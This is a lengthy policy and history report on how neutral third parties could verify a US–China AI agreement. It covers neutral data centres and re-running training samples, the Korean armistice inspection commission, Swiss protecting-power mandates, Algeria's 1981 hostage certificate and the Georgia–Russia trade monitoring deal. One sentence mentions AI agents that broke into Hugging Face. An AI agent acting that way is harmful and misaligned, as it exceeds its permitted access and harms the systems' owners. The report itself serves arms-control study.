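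Scher and colleagues leave out such a panel because they want decisions to reflect the fact that no agreement can work without both powers. A country that loses a vote on its own security can leave. A neutral panel might be more acceptable if it could only order an inspection and not rule on guilt. The draft also allows for neutral individuals. Both the inspected country and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, which would favour people from neither. The head of the technical body could also come from a third country, although the council could dismiss that person at any time, which would weaken the protection a fixed term is supposed to give.

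A more ambitious design would have the host hold some of the rivals' computing power as a kind of bond. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could gradually move some of their computing power to neutral territory, where each would risk losing it by abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which a third country's authorities could confiscate or destroy the equipment, but they leave it out of their draft. The host would then enforce the agreement as well as house a checker. It would need far more chips than the 750 in the example and would have to be willing to seize a superpower's property. Few small states would want that job, and Trump's November remarks about data centres abroad suggest that Washington would not offer it.

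### What remains untested

These proposals are all still at the design stage. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that lets a developer prove exactly what computations it ran while keeping them fully private. They think construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, but say the main obstacles are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They call the development of such sites a major crux for AI verification and acknowledge that it may prove infeasible.

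Scher and Thiergart expect that re-running samples could take one to five years to develop. When they wrote in November 2024, confidential computing on the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, but a large model needs many chips working together. Nvidia also had not designed it to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Newer chips may do better, but they would have to resist an intelligence service that has years to prepare and, in the host's case, controls the area around the facility.

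The designs also suit some promises better than others. The scheme from Harack and colleagues cannot, on its own, verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send or receive data that the record does not capture. This limitation matters little for a cap on training but a great deal for AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, the systems most likely to trigger the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September.

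Engineers could test part of this without any treaty. Harack and colleagues suggest that a national regulator could build its own "neutral" facility to check compliance with domestic law without seeing private data, and that companies and civil society groups would inspect the facility. American companies that distrust one another could then find out whether re-running works, how often it raises false alarms and what it costs. They would learn much less about whether the Chinese government would believe the result, or whether a host government would avoid interfering with the facility during a crisis.

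## The Korean armistice commission: what the archives show

The United States and China have already tried using neutral countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement. The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea on 27 July 1953 was between the UN Command, the American-led coalition that had fought for South Korea, and the North Korean army together with the Chinese People's Volunteers. It forbade both sides to bring in reinforcements and created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), made up of Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officers, to watch for them. The NNSC's inspections lasted less than three years.

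### Each side picks its own neutrals

The UN Command first asked for unrestricted mutual inspections, which the North Korean and Chinese negotiators refused. On 3 December 1951 they proposed instead that countries neutral in the war do the inspecting, and only at agreed ports of entry. The use of neutral inspectors was therefore a concession to the North Korean and Chinese side. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, describes the outcome as a weakened form of what the UN Command had wanted.

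The two sides then had to agree on who was neutral. The UN Command named Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, and the other side named Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union, so in May 1952 each side dropped one name. The *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (The World and Japan Database, 1953) defines neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not taken part in the Korean hostilities, a definition that does not mention alliances. Switzerland's foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, observed in a November 1953 speech that two of the neutrals had military alliances with a power supplying one of the armies.

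He was not comfortable with his own country's position either. In August 1952 he told his cabinet colleagues that the Swiss would be "the neutrals of the USA and the UN", chosen by one warring party and only accepted by the other. Six days later, a paper from his ministry predicted much of what followed. The ministry expected the Polish and Czechoslovak members never to confirm a violation by North Korea or China, so only the UN Command would ever be accused. It also warned that inspectors would see what entered Korea but would have to take each army's word for what left.

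The ministry still recommended accepting, because a refusal could have wrecked the armistice. The Swiss government also wanted to show that neutrality could be useful, since both Washington and Moscow had taken a poor view of Switzerland's neutrality during the Second World War. In April 1953 it sent Washington a note saying that it would act for both parties and not as the agent of the side that had chosen it.

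South Korea did not sign the armistice, and nobody had obtained its consent, although half of the ports of entry were on its territory. In July 1953 the Swiss foreign ministry's legal service concluded that Switzerland could not take part without that consent, but the government had already decided to do so.

### The rules on paper

The inspectors' work was based on two paragraphs of the armistice. Paragraph 13(c) banned troop reinforcements but allowed each side to rotate in up to 35,000 men a month, one for each man who left. Total arrivals since the armistice could never exceed total departures. Paragraph 13(d) banned additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. An army could replace what it had lost, worn out or used up, but only "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type".

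Troops and arms had to pass through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. They included seaports, railway stations and airfields. Each army had to report troop movements daily and account for every incoming shipment of arms. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) had twenty inspection teams. Ten were stationed at the ports, and ten waited near Panmunjom, the meeting place on the front line, ready to travel wherever either side reported a violation outside the demilitarised zone.

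The drafters noticed the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman later modelled. Paragraph 42(c) required inspectors to make sure that no reinforcements were arriving but gave them no right to examine the "secret designs or characteristics" of any weapon. Inspectors could see that a crate held one fighter of a familiar model, but they could not check whether it had a better radar than the fighter it replaced. The test of "same effectiveness" therefore depended largely on outward appearance.

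The three bodies that handled a suspected violation all had even numbers.

| Body | Members | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection team | At least four officers | Half from Sweden and Switzerland, half from Poland and Czechoslovakia |
| NNSC | Four senior officers | One from each of the four countries |
| Military Armistice Commission | Ten officers | Five from each side's forces |

The Military Armistice Commission, to which the NNSC reported, had no chairman. The NNSC's presidency rotated, and nobody had a casting vote. An inspection team's report carried weight only if the whole team submitted it, because the armistice treated reports from individual members as "informational only". The Military Armistice Commission had to wait for the NNSC's evaluation before taking final action on a team's report.

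In effect, an accusation needed support from the neutrals chosen by the accused side, first in the team and then in the NNSC, and finally from the accused side itself. Either pair of countries could also block business without voting by staying away, because the NNSC could act only when equal numbers from both pairs were present.

### Inspections with two hours' notice

Each army had to provide the inspectors with transport, communications, drivers and interpreters in its own territory. The NNSC could bring its own staff, but only from the four member countries. Poland and Czechoslovakia sent about 300 men each and ran their own supplies and communications. Sweden sent 75 men and Switzerland 96, and both relied on the armies they were inspecting.

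*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) uses Swedish, Swiss and Korean accounts to reconstruct what the inspection teams saw. In the North, the teams had to give two hours' notice of a check and could not see original documents. At Manpo, a railway crossing on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched North Korea's declaration exactly. This proved little, because the North Koreans had chosen which trains to declare. At Sinanju, the inspectors had no traffic to inspect.

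Sven Grafström, the first head of the Swedish delegation, described a visit to the border town of Sinuiju in November 1953. About thirty people, including interpreters and liaison officers, inspected one railway station and found many boxes of apples. At a second station they found scrap metal. Grafström asked whether the team could cross the bridge over the Yalu River as tourists, and his hosts refused twice, telling him it was a border. He thought effective control would take around a hundred inspection sites instead of five.

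James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, writes that there is strong evidence that North Korea brought in military aircraft at places other than the ports of entry. He worked for one of the parties, but the claim is plausible, because the armistice provided for supervision at only five ports of entry in North Korea and relied on the North to comply along the rest of its long land border. The mobile teams were meant to cover that gap, but only four of the ten went into action before the end of 1953, and the number of teams was then cut to six on a Swiss proposal.

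The South was more open at first. Inspectors there watched large American troop rotations, and according to a Swedish military history, the southern side reported quickly and "probably fairly". Grafström, however, found the UN Command careless with its paperwork. From April 1954 the southern side also withheld original documents and required inspectors to apply in advance to check troops. Zala and colleagues write that North Korea had permitted no inspections at its ports since that February, so the southern restrictions may have been retaliation. Neither side was penalized for obstruction, so the South had little reason to stay open.

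### What even splits did to findings

The NNSC had its first split within a month. On 24 August 1953 the North Korean and Chinese side asked for a mobile team to visit three prisoner-of-war camps in the South, where it said the UN Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross. The team went, but the NNSC could not agree on what the team had found and sent no joint report.

In October the UN Command, citing intelligence, in turn accused North Korea of smuggling in jet fighters in crates after the armistice, and asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a shipment could have been possible and refused to send a team, then complained of a formal error in the request. When a team finally reached the airfield, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the flight log to check whether the fighters had been there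 since the war, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovak side proposed a joint report saying that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, and again no report went out.

Each pair of neutrals could block the other's conclusion, whether accusation or acquittal. The NNSC left each government believing what it had believed before, as a host that suppresses every flag would. The two episodes also suggest that replacing the inspectors would not have been enough, because even four impartial officers at Uiju would have lacked the flight log.

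Voting in pairs gradually weakened the Swiss delegation's independence. Zala and colleagues report that the Polish and Czechoslovak members always agreed their tactics in advance. If Switzerland abstained, they outvoted Sweden two to one, so Switzerland had to side with Sweden to tie the vote. A Swiss diplomat complained that this made his country look like one party's advocate. The delegation's first head, Friedrich Rihner, acknowledged in his final report that he had not always been able to be truly neutral.

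The delegates also answered to their governments. During the Geneva conference on Korea in the spring of 1954, Petitpierre told the Swiss delegation to consult Bern on every decision outside normal routine. The delegations mostly got on very well in private but were confrontational on the record. As late as 1985, the head of the Polish delegation told the Swiss he was pleased that his Czechoslovak colleague had missed a dinner, because he could at last speak freely. Choosing people of good character for an AI attestor would not help much if they had to vote as their governments wished.

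Another commission in Korea, the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, dealt with prisoners of war who did not want to go home. It consisted of the same four countries plus India, which chaired it. When two delegations proposed forcing prisoners to listen to officials from their home side, India, Sweden and Switzerland opposed it. Chinese radio attacked all three, and Petitpierre wondered in public whether it was preparing to blame them if the repatriation failed. The fifth member could break a tie, but the losing side treated the majority as partisan. A neutral chair with a casting vote on an AI inspection panel could be treated the same way.

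### How the inspections ended

By 1954 the American and South Korean governments wanted to dissolve the NNSC. They argued that North Korea was rearming unseen while inspectors in the South prevented the UN Command from replacing obsolete equipment. The American scholar Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson cites, called the commission "worse than useless" because it could not stop the North's build-up but held back the American response. Lee adds that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations used their access to gather intelligence in South Korea.

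The Swiss documents contain a less flattering explanation of American policy. If the United States had strengthened its forces in the South, the NNSC would have had to record a violation by the UN Command, so Washington tried to get rid of the commission first. It pressed Sweden and Switzerland to walk out so that they would take the blame. Both explanations may well be true. The second describes a worse danger for an attestor than punishment after an unwelcome report, because a government that plans to break a limit has reason to undermine the attestor before there is anything to report.

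Sweden and Switzerland wanted to leave. The mission had cost the Swiss nearly 5 million francs by the end of 1954, and the army struggled to find staff officers whom private employers could spare for six months. But withdrawing on American terms would have looked like a favor to Washington. Switzerland therefore stayed to protect its neutrality, the same concern that had made it hesitate to join the commission.

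Meanwhile, hostility in South Korea rose. Around New Year 1955, the country's police chief urged the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors to leave "peacefully", since he could not guarantee their safety. On 31 January, the commander of the UN Command proposed to the Pentagon that the commission be abolished.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command's senior representative, General Robert Gard, announced that the Command was suspending the NNSC's inspections in the South. He blamed North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction, and did not mention the restrictions his own side had imposed. By his count, the North had submitted 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had submitted 1,969 over the same period. The NNSC's members agreed unanimously to withdraw the teams provisionally, and the order took effect on 9 June with about four hours'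 notice. By 12 June the teams from both North and South were back in Panmunjom. The suspension broke the armistice, which allowed changes only by mutual agreement.

The UN Command next suspended the ban on new weapons in paragraph 13(d). In May 1957 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. On 21 June the Command declared that it would not observe the ban again until the North had shown that it would comply and the military balance had been restored.

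The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the NNSC to condemn this as a violation. The Swedish and Swiss members replied that the matter was outside the commission's mandate and that it could not act on such a question unless it was united. They did not agree, so the commission made no finding, even though the responsible party had announced the breach at a meeting. The lack of evidence therefore cannot have been the commission's only problem.

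### Presence without inspection

The NNSC survived as a small diplomatic outpost. Its Swiss delegation fell from 96 men to about 15 in 1956 and nine by 1959. It analysed reports of troop movements that it could no longer check. Those who think the commission succeeded mostly have this later period in mind.

The commission's defenders argue that its presence helped prevent another war. A Swedish officer who served at Panmunjom in 1957 thought that a neutral body stationed where fighting would begin must restrain any aggressor. According to his successor, North Korean and Chinese officers repeatedly said in private that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. The commission also carried messages. After North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations used their contacts on the northern side to try to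 mediate. Their closeness to the North damaged inspections but was useful here, much as Kydd's work on biased mediators would predict.

Jonsson concludes that the commission contributed to securing peace even after losing its original mandate. Zala and colleagues broadly agree, but say it never really fulfilled its intended purpose. The evidence for a stabilising effect is thin. Much of it comes from members of the delegations, who had reason to think their work worthwhile, or from courtesies that officers showed them. American troops also stayed in South Korea under a defence treaty, and their effect is hard to separate from that of a few neutral officers. The commission's presence did not prevent the worst incidents, such as the killing of two American officers with axes in 1976.

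The timing of the praise for the NNSC also weakens its defenders' case, because each side valued the commission when it was not effectively inspecting that side. South Korea and the UN Command came to appreciate it only after 1957, when it could no longer interfere with their rearmament. The North had always said it valued the commission, but had been blocking inspections since 1953.

A better argument for the commission is that it made the armistice possible. In 1954 the Swiss foreign ministry called its existence an essential condition for the truce, and the negotiating history supports this, since the North had rejected direct inspections and the UN Command insisted on some form of control. A weak verification body can therefore help two rivals sign an agreement that is worth having for other reasons. In Korea the main benefit was an end to the fighting, and the truce held after the arms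 limits collapsed. An agreement to cap AI training would have no comparable benefit, so it would achieve little if nobody could verify the cap.

### When neutrals change sides

North Korea eventually turned against the neutrals it had helped to choose. After communist rule ended in eastern Europe, Poland and Czechoslovakia were no longer friendly to it. In March 1991 the UN Command appointed a South Korean general as its senior representative, and North Korea stopped attending full meetings of the Military Armistice Commission, arguing that South Korea had never signed the armistice. North Korea used Czechoslovakia's breakup to expel the Czechoslovak delegation in April 1993. China withdrew from the Military Armistice Commission in 1994, and North Korea expelled the Polish delegation early in 1995.

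With no northern members present, the NNSC could no longer take valid decisions. The Swiss and Swedish delegations went on meeting in their hut on the demarcation line to show that the armistice still existed. Poland kept its seat, and its representative travelled to Panmunjom through South Korea to sign documents.

Sweden's position has changed too. In his 1953 speech, Petitpierre distinguished Sweden from Poland and Czechoslovakia because it had taken on no military commitments. It did so when it joined NATO on 7 March 2024. Poland and the Czech Republic had joined in 1999 and Slovakia in 2004, so Switzerland is the only original member of the commission still outside the alliance.

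None of this affects Sweden's formal right to its seat, because the armistice defines a neutral nation only as one whose forces did not fight in Korea. The definition has lasted because it depends on a past fact that no later government can change, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to which countries a rival would trust today. Under a US–China agreement on AI, Sweden could still be a credible American nominee, but Beijing would have little reason to accept it as a neutral chair.

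A treaty that names particular countries as neutrals therefore runs the risk that their foreign policy will change over the decades. In 1951 the American official who first approached the Swiss spoke of a mission of six months or more, and Swiss officers were still in Panmunjom seventy years after the armistice. An AI agreement could instead require both powers to reconfirm the neutral members every few years, although that would give each power a regular chance to remove an inspector it disliked.

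### What would carry over to AI

Panels nominated by the two sides are likely to be used again, because each power can accept its rival's nominees if it has an equal number of its own. Korea is a strong argument against letting such panels decide individual cases. They could instead set the pass mark before anyone knows which side a result will hurt, and let machines apply it to each case. People would still have to resolve disputes over ambiguous results, and a panel with equal numbers from each side could still deadlock.

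Inspectors would also depend on the inspected country again, for visas and building passes rather than the armies' trains and jeeps. A register of declared data centres would miss undeclared ones, just as checks at the ten ports missed anything that entered elsewhere. Depositing hashes in advance would improve on the 1953 arrangements, but a developer could still withhold the records behind them, as the base commander at Uiju withheld his flight log. The agreement would therefore have to count a refusal as a failed check without a vote.

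Technical progress put pressure on the armistice within about two years, when the UN Command complained that it was stuck with obsolete weapons. With AI, that pressure would probably come sooner. A piece-for-piece rule for AI chips would be meaningless unless it measured computing power, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Either side would attack a cap on total computing power whenever it suspected the other of exceeding it. The country with the freer press and companies that disclose more would probably feel more tightly bound, as the UN Command did.

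Inspectors under an AI treaty could also lack the consent of the people they inspect, as the armistice inspectors did in Korea. South Korea had not signed the armistice, and its government made the inspectors' work harder and then dangerous. AI companies would not sign a treaty between Washington and Beijing, but they would own most of the buildings, records and machines that an attestor needed to see.

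Two features of the Korean case would not carry over to AI verification. Inspectors in Korea could in principle avoid military secrets by counting men and crates at a port, but an attestor checking a training run would not have that option. Any calming effect the NNSC had came from its position between two armies, where an attack would have had to pass neutral officers, whereas staff at a computing site in Geneva or Singapore would not be in an attacker's path.

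## Protecting powers and neutral certifiers: diplomatic practice

The neutral officers in Korea had to look for things that two armies wanted to hide. Neutral states usually do more modest work between enemies, such as issuing passports, carrying messages and looking after empty embassies. A state that does this work, called a protecting power, represents one country's interests in another when the two are at war or have no diplomatic relations. The practice involves very little checking, but it is useful evidence of how rivals accept or reject a third country.

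Two other arrangements were closer to what an attestor does. In 1981 Algeria certified that Iran had released its American hostages, and in 2011 Russia and Georgia agreed that a private company would monitor trade between them.

### Appointment by consent

Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that nearly every state has joined, applies when two countries break off relations. The receiving state, where the embassy stands, must keep protecting the building, its contents and its archives, even in war. The country that has withdrawn its diplomats may entrust the building and the protection of its interests and citizens to a third state, but only one "acceptable to the receiving State". Under Article 46, a country with no embassy in the receiving state may have another country's embassy look after its interests temporarily, if the receiving state consents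 beforehand.

Three governments therefore have to agree. Switzerland's foreign ministry, the FDFA, writes in *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980* that it may volunteer or wait for a request, provided everyone involved agrees. Neither article of the convention lists grounds for refusal or guarantees the protecting power a minimum term.

A protecting power also works for one side. Switzerland represents the United States in Iran, while Pakistan represents Iran in the United States. Iran has to tolerate the Swiss but doesn't have to believe they are impartial between it and Washington, whereas an attestor would need to be seen as impartial.

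The Geneva Conventions of 1949 give protecting powers a job more like inspection. In a war between states, they help scrutinise how each side treats its captives. Article 126 of the Third Convention lets their delegates visit any place that holds prisoners of war and interview prisoners without witnesses. The detaining state may stop a visit only temporarily and for imperative military necessity. But the delegates need that state's approval, and it can avoid their visits entirely by not accepting a protecting power. States have appointed protecting powers in only a handful of wars since 1949, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has done most of the visiting instead.

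A protocol added to the conventions in 1977 sets out a method for finding a protecting power acceptable to both sides. The Red Cross committee may ask one side to list at least five states that it would like in the role, and ask the enemy to list at least five that it would admit. The committee then approaches any state on both lists, so the method fails if the lists don't overlap. China has joined the protocol and the United States has not, but nothing prevents them from using the same method for an AI agreement. Each government could give its list to an intermediary without publicly endorsing a country that its rival also likes.

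### Switzerland's mandates and the war in Iran

During the Second World War, Switzerland represented 35 states under more than 200 separate mandates. The FDFA's list, last updated in December 2024, has eight mandates. Switzerland represents Iran in Egypt and in Canada, the United States in Iran, and Ecuador in Venezuela. It also represents Russia and Georgia in each other's capitals, and does the same for Mexico and Ecuador.

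Some of these mandates require little work from Switzerland. Russia and Georgia, for example, staff their own offices, called interests sections, under Swiss protection. According to Swiss Review, a protecting power may charge the country it represents for its expenses, but Switzerland has sometimes waived the charge where the two sides supply their own staff. Low costs make the role easy to offer, but an attestor with engineers and a computing site would need a much larger and steadier budget.

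The best-known mandate is Switzerland's representation of American interests in Iran. It dates from 1980, after students had seized the American embassy in Tehran and the United States had broken off relations. The Swiss embassy has handled passport applications, helped American citizens, and passed messages between the two governments.

War tested this arrangement in 2026. On 26 February, American and Iranian delegations held talks in Geneva about Iran's nuclear programme through Omani go-betweens. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran* reports that Switzerland temporarily closed its Tehran embassy on 11 March, and the ambassador and the five other remaining Swiss staff left the country by land. The Swiss foreign ministry said that the mandate "can be exercised independently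 of geographical location". Washington accepted the closure and thanked the embassy's staff, according to Anews' *Switzerland closes Iran embassy over increasing security risk* (2026).

The ministry's claim is plausible for messages, which a diplomat can pass on from Bern. It is less convincing for consular work. It would be wrong for inspections, because an attestor whose staff had left China could not count chips there, although it could still keep a register of them.

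Several countries then shared the work of the peace talks. *Iranian delegation arrives in Switzerland to follow up on Islamabad memorandum* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, credits Pakistan with mediating the memorandum that Washington and Tehran had signed. The delegations met on 21 June at the Bürgenstock resort in Switzerland. Pakistan and Qatar joined them, according to The National's *US-Iran talks get off to a shaky start* (2026), and RFE/RL's *Delegations Gather For US-Iran Summit Amid Fragile Regional Truce* lists the same four delegations. Switzerland hosted the talks, but states with closer ties to the parties mediated, as Kydd's model of biased mediators would suggest.

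Zhang (2026) describes an era of competing mediators in *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing*. Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster's international service, writes that this competition threatens Switzerland's "business model", because neutrality and a well-known venue no longer secure influence if other states have better contacts. That matters less for an attestor, which needs access and technical skill more than friendly relations. But it suggests that the United States and Iran see Switzerland primarily as a venue and a communication channel, and that a country that wants a larger role has to offer something else.

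The mandate has critics in Switzerland too. In Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran*, the Social Democratic senator Franziska Roth argues that the mandate was the main reason Switzerland took a soft line on Tehran, and that it led the country to skip certain European Union sanctions. Roland Rino Büchel, a Swiss People's Party member of parliament, thinks the mandate is overrated and describes it as mostly consular services such as visas. Roth opposes the policy, and the government may have had other motives. But if she is right, Iran gained some influence over Swiss policy because Switzerland wanted to keep the mandate. The host of an AI attestor could face the same dilemma whenever Washington asked it to join sanctions on Chinese companies.

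### Russia's refusal of Switzerland

In August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Switzerland and Ukraine finished negotiating a mandate for Switzerland to represent Ukrainian interests in Russia. Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine* reports that the text was secret, that its main purpose was consular help for Ukrainians living in Russia, and that it needed Moscow's consent to take effect.

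Russia refused the next day. Ivan Nechayev, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" and joined illegal Western sanctions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral* (2022). He also complained that Bern had negotiated with Kyiv despite knowing Moscow's position, which he saw as proof that Switzerland did not care about Russia's interests, according to *Switzerland cannot represent Ukrainian interests after losing neutrality* by the Russian state agency TASS.

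Because Russia's consent was required, Russia alone could decide whether Switzerland was neutral enough. It did not have to prove that Switzerland had broken any rule, and no court or panel could review its decision. Switzerland's position that economic sanctions are compatible with the law of neutrality therefore could not help its case.

Russia was also selective about Swiss help. It rejected a new service that Ukraine wanted but kept an existing one that it used itself. According to the FDFA's list, Switzerland still represented Russia in Georgia more than two years after Nechayev declared Swiss neutrality lost. The sanctions may have caused real resentment, but they evidently did not lead Russia to refuse all Swiss help.

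A government can block a neutral country without accusing it of anything. In 2019 the United States agreed to let Switzerland represent it in Venezuela, but Swissinfo reports that the Venezuelan government never approved the arrangement.

Beijing or Washington could treat an attestor's host in the same way. Every plausible host has trade, arms purchases or sanctions that one of them could cite against it, and either government would be most tempted to do so just before an awkward inspection. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by asking for each government's consent once, for a fixed term, and having an outside appointing authority decide later objections. A government determined to leave could still do so, but it would have to break the agreement openly rather than claim that the host was no longer neutral.

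### Algeria's certificate

Algeria's role in ending the Iran hostage crisis is the clearest case of a third country certifying compliance between two hostile governments. The United States had responded to the seizure of its embassy in November 1979 by freezing Iran's assets. By January 1981, Iran still held 52 Americans. Each government feared that if it released the money or the hostages first, the other would not follow through.

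The United States and Iran made their commitments through Algeria rather than in a treaty signed with each other. Each told Algeria what it accepted, and Algeria then announced both countries' commitments in the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main text of what became known as the Algiers Accords. Under President Jimmy Carter's statement of 19 January, the accompanying undertakings would bind both countries once Algeria received Carter's (1981) signed acceptance and an equivalent one from Iran.

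The exchange used an escrow account, in which an outsider holds money until somebody meets a condition. It had five steps.

1. The United States moved Iranian cash, securities and gold to the Bank of England, into accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank. The required total was $7.955 billion, including about 1.6 million ounces of gold.
2. The Bank of England confirmed the deposit to Algeria's central bank, which notified the governments. Iran then had to let the hostages leave immediately.
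3. An Air Algérie aircraft flew the 52 from Tehran to Algiers, as Chikhaoui (2021) recounts in *40 Years Later*.
4. The Algerian government certified to its central bank that all 52 had safely left Iran. Washington had given Algeria a list of their names the previous November.
5. Algeria's central bank told the Bank of England to pay out.

Iran's central bank received about $2.87 billion, just over a third of the total. The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans from groups of banks that included American ones, and kept $1.418 billion for other debts and disputed amounts.

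Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the money went back to the United States. If the United States withdrew but Algeria certified the departure within the 72 hours, Iran still got paid. The United States therefore could not avoid paying by cancelling just before the aircraft left, and Iran could not collect anything while it held the hostages.

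American officials were planning to rely on an Algerian certificate more than two months before the final deal. A draft order from the White House (1980), dated 8 November, would have released Iranian assets once Algeria certified that the hostages were out.

Algeria had the motive that Kydd worries about. It had spent months on the negotiations and wanted them to succeed, which gave it some reason to certify too early. Washington could accept that risk because a false certificate would have been exposed within hours, when the aircraft landed without the people on the list. Washington still had to trust Algeria for those hours, since the money would already have moved. Algeria did not need an established reputation as an impartial inspector, because the question was simple and the answer would soon be visible.

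Not every participant had to be neutral. Iran let the Bank of England hold the money, even though Britain was a close American ally, because the bank acted only on Algeria's instructions. An AI agreement could separate custody from judgement in the same way by letting an American or Chinese ally run a data store while a more distant state held the authority to release anything from it.

### The disputes that followed

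After issuing the certificate, Algeria could do little more than ask about what came next. Soon after the release, remarks in Washington about whether the new administration would respect the accords worried the Algerian government. A note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* records that Algeria asked for an explanation.

The accords left later disagreements to a tribunal in The Hague, which the two governments paid for equally. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six were to choose the other three, including the president. If they could not agree, the tribunal's rules let an outside appointing authority choose. Charles Moons, the head of the Dutch supreme court, filled that role. Individual cases usually went to panels of three, with one member appointed by each government and a neutral judge who could break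 the kind of tie that would have paralysed the commission in Korea.

The appointing authority also protected the neutral judges. In 1982 Iran tried to remove a Swedish member, Nils Mangård, by declaring that it had lost confidence in him. Moons, the appointing authority, rejected the challenge, and Mangård stayed. Russia's declaration about Switzerland forty years later succeeded because nobody had the power to reject it.

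One dispute concerned the $3.667 billion sent to New York, which was more than the loans required, partly because Iran had already paid some of the banks directly. By the end of March 1986 the leftover balance, with interest, was about $485 million. Iran wanted it back at once, and the United States argued that the two governments had to negotiate over it. In *Award No. ITL 63-A15 (I:G)-FT* (1986), the tribunal found that it had authority to hear the case and that the United States could not keep Iranian money not needed for the agreed purposes. One certificate from Algeria had settled whether the hostages had left, but five years later the parties were still litigating what the agreement meant.

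### The Georgia–Russia trade corridors

The 2011 agreement dealt with a harder subject, the movement of goods across disputed territory. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Georgia considers both regions part of its territory, but its customs officers could not work there or see what entered from Russia.

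Georgia's one strong source of leverage over Russia was its membership in the World Trade Organization, which Russia wanted to join and which admits new members by consensus. Swissinfo reports that Swiss mediation removed the remaining obstacles in 2011. That November, the two countries signed a deal to exchange customs data and have a private company, engaged through Switzerland, monitor cargo in three trade corridors. Two of the corridors crossed the breakaway regions, and the third was an ordinary road crossing between Russia and Georgia. The deal identified the corridors by map coordinates, so neither government had to state where the border was.

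The arrangement resembles an attestor. Switzerland vouched for the process without inspecting anything itself, and a commercial firm would supply the staff. Each government would get information about places it could not inspect.

Georgia signed a contract with the Swiss inspection company SGS only in December 2017, and Russia followed in May 2018. The monitoring had not begun by the end of that decade, and it is unclear whether it has ever operated. The case is therefore evidence that rivals will agree to a private inspector under a neutral sponsor, but not that such an inspector works.

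The structure of the deal suggests two reasons why it stalled, though both are inferences, and quarrels over practical details may have mattered as much. Russia joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012, before any monitor was in place, which left it with little to gain from the corridors and Georgia without its best means of pressure. Cargo on two of the routes also had to cross land run by authorities who had not signed the agreement, a problem that the inspectors in South Korea had faced too.

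Algeria's arrangement used the opposite order, and payment came only after the certificate. A US–China agreement could copy that. If Washington offered to relax chip controls in return for inspections, for example, it could hold back the licences until the attestor had finished a first round at agreed sites. China would want similar protection, such as a deposit that it would keep if the United States withheld the chips after the inspections.

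### What each neutral had to check

| Arrangement | What the third party checks | When the rivals can see the answer for themselves | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss mandate in Iran | Nothing | Does not apply | Iran, by refusing consent |
| Visits to prisoners of war | Conditions in the camps | Often only when prisoners return home | The detaining state, by not accepting a protecting power |
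| Algeria's certificate, 1981 | Whether 52 named people had left Iran | Within hours | Either government, on 72 hours' notice, until the certificate |
| Georgia–Russia corridors, 2011 | Cargo on three routes | Only in part, since neither side controls a whole route | Either government, by delaying its contract |

Algeria's is the only arrangement in the table that certainly delivered a verdict on compliance between two hostile governments with money depending on it. Algeria also had the easiest question to answer. One case cannot prove that the arrangement worked because compliance was easy to see, since Iran and the United States both badly wanted the crisis to end in January 1981. But that visibility did reduce how much either side had to trust Algeria.

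Parts of an AI agreement could work similarly. An attestor could certify that a developer had shut down a named data centre or that a shipment of chips had arrived at a registered address, and the rival could partly confirm this by satellite or from the seller's records. A claim that a training run stayed below a limit would be much harder for the rival to check, like a claim about the contents of a sealed truck.

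### From a single certificate to continuous inspection

Algeria had to issue only one certificate, whereas a neutral computing site of the size described earlier might make about 90 checks a year, any of which could end in a dispute. If each check independently had a 1% chance of causing a dispute, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a year without one would be 0.99^90, or about 40%. Even a very reliable attestor would therefore probably face a dispute in its first year, and diplomatic practice offers few examples of a neutral state surviving repeated disputes with great powers.

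The tribunal in The Hague is the best of those examples. It decided thousands of claims and still existed more than forty years after the accords. But it judged past events from documents the parties submitted, and both sides could read the evidence and argue over it before the judges. An attestor would have to judge current work from records that one side must never see.

Diplomatic practice is also weak evidence that a neutral host could keep a developer's secrets. The United States and Iran have trusted Switzerland with confidential messages for decades, which counts in its favour, but a developer under inspection could not choose what to reveal, as the sender of a message can.

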